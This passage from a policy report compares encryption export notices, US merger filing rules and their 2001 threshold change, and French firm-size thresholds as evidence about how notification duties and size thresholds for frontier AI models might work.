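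Authors must still notify the department and the National Security Agency about public source code that uses "non-standard cryptography", meaning proprietary or unpublished encryption methods, including those that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* points out that open-source projects rarely meet this definition, because releasing the code publishes the method. If that reading is right, emailed notifications may have fallen by more than the 80% the department forecast.

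This history is some evidence against the fear that notification requirements tend to grow into licensing requirements. The agency that received the notices had recently licensed the same software and still had the staff and legal power to do so, but it accepted simple notices for two decades and then stopped requiring most of them. However, encryption was becoming part of ordinary commerce during this period, which gave officials less and less reason to restrict it. The same agency might act differently with a technology that seemed to be getting more dangerous.

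The notice was also more closely tied to licensing than the AI filings in California or New York. The licence requirement remained in the rules, and authors were exempt only if they sent the notice, so an author who forgot the email could be exporting a controlled item illegally. The general requirement still exists for other encryption products, although most qualify for an exemption. A government can bring a licence back more easily by narrowing an exemption than by passing a new law.

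### What the licence cost and what the forms measured

A notice that takes five minutes would cost $25 at the $300 an hour assumed earlier for engineers and lawyers. The AI reports proposed in 2024 would have taken each company at least 333 hours a year on average, enough time to complete about 4,000 of these notices.

The official estimates for the 2000 rule also show that time spent on forms is a poor measure of a licence's burden. The bureau expected the rule to cut one set of encryption paperwork from 703 hours a year to 692, and to take 200 hours off the department's general application form.

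Paperwork saved = (703 − 692) + 200 = 211 hours a year

At $300 an hour, that is about $63,000 for the whole industry. The rule had just opened most of the world's commercial market to American encryption of any strength, which was presumably worth far more. The figure is low partly because earlier exemptions for banks, health organisations and online merchants had already reduced the number of applications. It also leaves out the customers who bought from someone else while an American company waited, and the researchers who decided not to publish.

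Rules that treated weaker encryption more leniently caused another hidden harm. The strength of a well-designed system depends partly on the length of its key in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The 2000 rule freed mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from most controls after a review, and let companies upgrade older 40-bit and 56-bit products to that level. The table shows how long an attacker who could test a trillion keys a second would need to try every possible key.

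Time to try every key = 2^(key length) ÷ 10^12 per second

| Key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1 second |
| 56 bits | about 20 hours |
| 64 bits | about 7 months |
| 128 bits | about 10 billion billion years |

A company that kept its keys short to get easier treatment would have left its customers less secure, and their protection would have weakened each year as computers got faster. A developer that stopped training just short of a compute threshold would do less harm, because its model would only be somewhat less capable.

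### What this implies for openly released AI models

As with public encryption software, once a developer has posted an open-weight model's weights and other people have copied them, no government can recover every copy. The reasoning of the 2011 rule therefore applies to open-weight models, and officials who want to prevent the spread of a dangerous one have to act before its release. Supporters of AI notification can fairly cite the encryption email as proof that a notice can be cheap, quick and compatible with open-source work. It is much weaker evidence that such a notice would reduce the danger from AI, because the government had largely stopped trying to prevent the spread of public encryption code by the time it introduced the email requirement.

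Officials would learn very little from an email giving a frontier model's web address at the moment of release, because its public release is international news within hours. Such emails made more sense for encryption software, which might be an obscure package on a hobbyist's website. Officials would learn more from test results, and they would need them some weeks before release if they wanted to warn hospitals or software companies about new hacking abilities. A notice with test results would take more than five minutes to prepare, but the developer could still go ahead without permission.

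The encryption notice is a closer precedent for the many smaller groups that modify open models and post their own versions. Even a volunteer could send a short email, which partly addresses the Center for Data Innovation's concern about informal open-source projects. But officials would need a use for the emails. The Commerce Department chose to give up about four-fifths of its encryption notices, which suggests that it could do without most of the information in them.

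The free-speech objection would be stronger against an AI licence than against a notice. The panel in Bernstein's case objected that officials could stop publication indefinitely, whereas an author who only has to send an email can publish immediately. Some people still regard a notice as a burden on speech. The law firm Goodwin (2021) called the end of the encryption emails "a subtle but important win for free speech", and a researcher might dislike having to report a publication to an intelligence agency.

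It is less clear whether the objection protects model weights. Fletcher relied on the fact that programmers write source code for other people to read. A frontier model's weights are numbers, and even specialists cannot read them as an explanation of how the model works. A developer would have a better claim for its research papers and training code. It could also argue that other researchers study weights and build on them, but that is not the argument that persuaded the panel, and the panel's opinion no longer has legal force.

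A legislature that wanted the power to stop an open release could still avoid the faults the panel found by setting a specific standard for refusal, a firm deadline and a right to go to court. The safeguards in the FRONTIER Act and in Anthropic's draft bill would give a developer more protection than the 1996 encryption rules or the export controls that Commerce imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026. But a hearing held after the developer has posted the weights would come too late to keep them from spreading, so the government would have to know about an open release in advance.

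## Merger filings and size thresholds: the measured effects

The drug and chemical laws each changed several duties at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the filing. American merger law comes closer to an experiment, because in 2001 an amendment exempted well over a thousand deals a year from a government filing without changing the rules on which mergers are legal.

### How merger notification works

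Rival companies used to merge quietly, hoping that by the time officials found out, the two businesses would be too entangled to separate. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*. Both sides of a large deal must now notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before they combine. The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2024) sets out the steps:

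1. Once the companies have signed an agreement or a letter of intent, each files a form about itself and the deal.
2. They wait, usually for 30 days. The wait is 15 days for a cash tender offer, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares, and for some bankruptcy sales.
3. If neither agency acts in that time, they may close the deal.
4. An agency with concerns can make a "second request" for documents. The companies must then wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied.
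5. To stop the deal, the agency asks a federal court for an injunction.

Merger filing is notification with a waiting period, and officials need a judge to block a merger. Most companies only have to wait, since the agencies investigated 169 of the 1,637 mergers reported in 2020, according to *Stealth Mergers* (2024). Reported deals made up an average of 16.5% of American mergers and acquisitions a year between 2018 and 2022. Officials can also challenge deals below the reporting threshold, but they have to find out about them first.

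After almost 50 years, a merger can still go ahead if officials take no action during the waiting period. Congress turned the waiting periods for drugs and chemicals into approval requirements after 24 and 40 years, respectively, but merger law shows that this doesn't always happen. A possible reason is that officials can still sue after a merger has closed, so missing the deadline matters less to them.

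### What happened when the threshold rose

The 2001 amendment raised the main reporting threshold from about $10 million to $50 million, and filings fell by 70% between 2000 and 2002. In *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation*, Morzenti (2023) writes that Congress passed the change as four pages of a 320-page bill and didn't appear to expect such a large effect.

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change to study how companies behave when they no longer have to file. Merger activity rises and falls with the economy, so a simple count of mergers before and after 2001 would be misleading. Wollmann instead compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report, and within each group he compared mergers between competitors with other mergers.

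Effect of the exemption = (rise in competitor mergers relative to other mergers, among newly exempt deals) − (the same relative rise among deals still covered)

Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) gives the yearly averages. They leave out 2001 itself.

| Average per year | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings for newly exempt deals | 1,732 | 5 |
| Filings for deals still covered | 1,240 | 950 |
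| Investigations of newly exempt deals | 160 | 12 |
| Investigations of deals still covered | 286 | 250 |
| Mergers blocked, of any size | 13 | 9 |

Investigations of the newly exempt deals almost stopped, while those of larger deals fell only slightly. Companies responded by attempting about 324 more mergers between competitors each year than they otherwise would have. Wollmann also left out deals above $150 million to compare deals of more similar size. In that comparison, competitor mergers rose by 293 a year relative to other mergers among the newly exempt deals, and by 58 among those still covered. The difference of 235 a year is an increase of about 21%. Leaving out the software industry instead gave a similar result of 241 a year.

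Before the amendment, the agencies blocked about 13 of more than 3,600 mergers a year. They forced changes to others, but most of the filing's effect came from deals that companies never attempted because they expected officials to look at them. Wollmann points out in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that the Act affects whether companies must report a merger, not whether the merger is legal. A duty to notify can therefore change what companies do without requiring them to get official approval.

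The exemption also made companies more secretive. Antitrust lawyers warn clients that announcing a small deal can bring it to officials' attention, and after 2001 the number of mergers with undisclosed prices rose by nearly 50% relative to the rest. The 2019 study had to leave these deals out. Wollmann estimated their size and concluded that earlier work had missed more than half of the business that changed hands in exempt mergers between competitors.

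A newer study of the same amendment, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, compares industries that the change affected more with those it affected less. It associates the higher threshold with a shift towards larger deals, deals within one industry, and deals by repeat buyers. The pattern differed sharply between manufacturing and services, so the effects behind Wollmann's average probably vary a lot.

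### From 37 hours to 105 and back

Filling out the form takes little work compared with the merger itself. The FTC estimated that its previous form took an average of 37 hours to complete. In October 2024 it adopted a longer one, which took effect in February 2025 and required more information about the reasons for the deal, supply relationships between the two companies, and products that compete or soon might. The FTC estimated that this form took an average of 105 hours.

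The FTC expected the extra work to cost a total of $139.3 million a year, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Finalizes a Smaller Merger Tax, But a Tax Nonetheless*. FBT Gibbons' *HSR Process Reversion* (2026) puts the total added hours at 239,020.

Cost per hour = $139,300,000 ÷ 239,020 ≈ $583

| Form | Hours per filing | Cost at $583 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Old form | 37 | about $21,600 |
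| Expanded form, average | 105 | about $61,200 |
| Expanded form, buyer whose business overlaps with the target's | about 158 | about $92,100 |

*FTC Issues Final Rule Overhauling and Increasing the Burden of HSR Filings*, in Business Law Today, says the official estimates look low and predicts that companies will need two weeks or more to prepare a filing. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, AI reporting would have taken each company, on average, at least as much time every year as filling out nine of the old merger forms.

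All five FTC commissioners, from both parties, approved the expansion. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who now chairs the FTC, called the first draft a "nonstarter" but agreed that the old form left gaps. To win agreement, the FTC dropped several demands, including those for information about employees and drafts of deal documents.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and on 12 February 2026 Judge Kernodle, a federal judge in Texas, struck down the new form on two grounds (summarised in Milbank's *HSR "Re-Form"*, 2026). The Act lets the FTC require only what is "necessary and appropriate", and he held that the agency had not shown that the form's benefits outweighed its costs. He also found the rulemaking arbitrary because the FTC had offered no evidence of illegal mergers that the old form had let through and the new one would catch.

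According to WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026), the FTC replied that this was the wrong test. It had already said that it could not practically identify the illegal mergers it had missed. That is reasonable, since an agency seldom finds out what it would have learned from a better form. But if agencies never had to show a benefit, officials could keep adding to a form whenever they thought of another useful question.

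An appeals court refused on 19 March 2026 to keep the new form in force during the appeal. Companies can use the old form again, though the FTC still accepts the new one, according to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Stay on Court Order Vacating New HSR Form* (2026). During the waiting period, officials can ask companies to volunteer information that the old form leaves out, or require it through a second request.

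The dispute matters for AI because New York's new office can consider adding reporting requirements by rule. A statute with the merger law's wording would let developers challenge new requirements in court. It could also prevent officials from requiring reports on a new danger until they could prove that lacking the information had caused harm, which would be very difficult for a disaster that has not happened.

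### Deterrence or burden

The rise in competitor mergers after 2001 could mean that notification had been preventing harm, or that it had been discouraging ordinary business that companies pursued once the burden was gone.

Paperwork is a poor explanation for the rise in mergers between competitors. Before the amendment, a company buying a $10 million rival paid a filing fee of $45,000. The fee plus two old forms, priced at the recent hourly cost, comes to about $88,000, or 0.9% of the purchase price. More importantly, companies had to pay this whether or not they were competitors. If the forms had been deterring deals, other mergers should have risen as much as competitor mergers did.

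Scrutiny is a better explanation, but it can also stop harmless deals. A second request costs far more than the form, and competitors are much more likely to receive one, so two competitors with an innocent reason to merge might also give up. Wollmann's definition of competitors is also rough, because it covers any two companies with the same main industry code, including funeral homes in distant towns. *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) accepted the method but objected that the study did not show whether the extra mergers hurt anyone.

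*Mergers that Matter* (Feng, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) found that net prices of patented drugs rose by an average of 60% after purchases below the reporting threshold, while the rise after other purchases was small and not statistically significant. Wollmann found that unreported mergers of American dialysis clinics concentrated local markets and made care worse. He estimated that reporting every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million. For hospitals, however, average price increases were no different after unreported mergers than after reported ones.

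Morzenti found that unreported mergers between competitors led to 30% less patenting than mergers that companies still had to report. Mergers between companies in different lines of business were more likely to increase innovation, and the higher threshold did little damage among big technology companies, where such deals are common. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, but this is evidence that a notification duty can protect it, in this case by preserving competition.

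The deterrence reading has more support, at least for drugs and dialysis. That doesn't mean an AI notice would deter dangerous models. Merger filings deter anticompetitive mergers because American law forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition, and officials who learn of one can go to court. California, New York and Illinois have no similar ban on releasing a dangerous model, so a developer that reports a serious risk has less to fear from the report. Anthropic's draft bill, under which officials would have to persuade a judge to halt a model, is closer to merger law in this respect.

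A merger filing describes a transaction that the parties have already agreed to, usually between two businesses with years of accounts. Wollmann's results therefore do not show how companies would respond to a duty to report a technology they are still developing, whose capabilities they may not yet know.

### French firms with 49 employees

Any size threshold gives a company near it a reason to stay small. The best-known measurement of this effect on innovation comes from France, where firms with 50 or more employees face much more demanding labour rules, including a requirement to have a works council.

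Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French firms on both sides of that line. ITIF (2021) describes an earlier draft that covered more than 150,000 firms between 1994 and 2007. The researchers looked at two things:

- **How many firms innovate.** The share of firms that innovate, measured by patents, falls sharply just below 50 employees.
- **How firms respond to new demand.** Firms usually innovate more when the market for their products grows for reasons outside their control. Firms just below the threshold respond much less.

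The second result is more persuasive than the first because it compares how firms react when their market grows. A firm with 49 employees might innovate less for many reasons, but it is hard to see why it would also pass up a growing market unless it wanted to avoid hiring a fiftieth employee.

The researchers then built a model in which firms choose how much to innovate, knowing that success may push them over the size threshold. In the working-paper version, they estimated that the rules reduce economy-wide innovation by about 5.4%, a loss to consumers equivalent to 2.2% of their spending. Four-fifths of the loss came from each firm innovating less. The rest came from fewer firms entering the market and from too much production staying in small firms.

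The rules reduced only incremental innovation, meaning improvements to existing technology. The researchers identified these improvements from the patents' wording and how often later patents cited them. Suppose crossing the threshold costs a firm €100,000 a year. The firm would lose money on an improvement that added €60,000 to its yearly profit before that cost and raised its workforce from 49 to 52, but it would still gain from a breakthrough worth €1 million a year. The rules also pushed firms towards inventions that replace workers with machines, which let them grow without hiring.

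Aghion and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the rules are bad, since they counted only the losses, and society might value job security enough to accept them. French labour law is also a much heavier burden than a notice because it applies every day to a firm's whole workforce, so the 5.4% is not an estimate of what a filing requirement would do to AI. The same method could still be used to study AI filing rules, and a threshold in those rules could also affect firms that never reach it.

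### Bunching below an AI threshold

Economists call an unusual number of firms or deals just below a threshold "bunching". To measure it, they estimate how many there would have been if the numbers changed smoothly with size, then count the excess. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found 28% to 45% more deals than expected just below the American merger threshold. The law forbids companies to manipulate a deal's value to avoid filing, but they have some freedom in how they pay. The FTC reviewed small purchases by the five largest technology companies and found that many would have been reportable if the thresholds had counted debt, deferred pay and later payments to the sellers.

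Deals can cluster at a filing threshold even when nobody is trying to avoid filing. Negotiators like round numbers, so Wollmann found 293 deals at exactly $50 million but only seven between $49.85 million and $49.95 million. Economists studying AI thresholds would have to separate avoidance from the effects of revenue targets and standard training budgets.

Whether an AI developer would stay below a threshold depends on what it would save and what it would give up by doing so. One example is a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and is approaching $500 million in annual revenue, where the heavier state duties begin. The example assumes that paperwork costs $100,000 a year, as in the lowest estimate for the federal rule, that New York and Illinois each charge the company $500,000, and that the Illinois audit costs $1 million.

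Yearly cost of crossing = $100,000 + (2 × $500,000) + $1,000,000 = $2.1 million

If the company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue, it needs this much more revenue to cover the cost:

Extra revenue needed = $2.1 million ÷ 0.20 = $10.5 million

Only a company expecting revenue between $500 million and $510.5 million would gain by limiting its revenue to $500 million. A company whose revenue doubles every year would pass through that range in about 11 days, whereas a French workshop can stay at 49 employees for a decade. Bunching at the revenue threshold is therefore unlikely unless the duties become much heavier.

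The computing threshold is easier to avoid. A developer planning 1.05×10^26 operations could stop about 5% early and probably lose very little ability, while one planning three times the threshold would have to give up two-thirds of its training. The benefit of staying below the threshold is also small, because California requires little of developers below the revenue threshold. Since later fine-tuning counts towards the total, a developer just under the computing threshold might put off some of it, including training meant to make the model safer. This would resemble the French result, in which firms near the size threshold gave up small improvements and pursued large ones.

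Heavier duties at the same threshold would give developers more reason to stay below it. If a model earns $1 billion in its first 120 days, as assumed earlier, a mandatory 30-day wait would put up to $250 million of revenue at risk. A developer might then cut a training run by far more than 5% to avoid the wait. Legislators who later add a waiting period or an approval requirement to an existing threshold should expect more bunching than the original notice caused.

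There is very little evidence that any AI company has done this. Claude 3.7, trained on just under 10^26 operations, is only one case. There is even less evidence for the revenue threshold, because California's law took effect only in January 2026 and the leading developers have revenues far above $500 million.

A proper test would need the training computation of dozens of models, which outsiders can usually estimate only roughly. Regulators could collect these figures by asking developers somewhat below the main threshold for a one-line notice, since notices from those above it would not show who stopped short. They could also copy the merger law's ban on manipulation, but it would be harder to enforce for AI because a developer that ended a training run early could say that the model had stopped improving.
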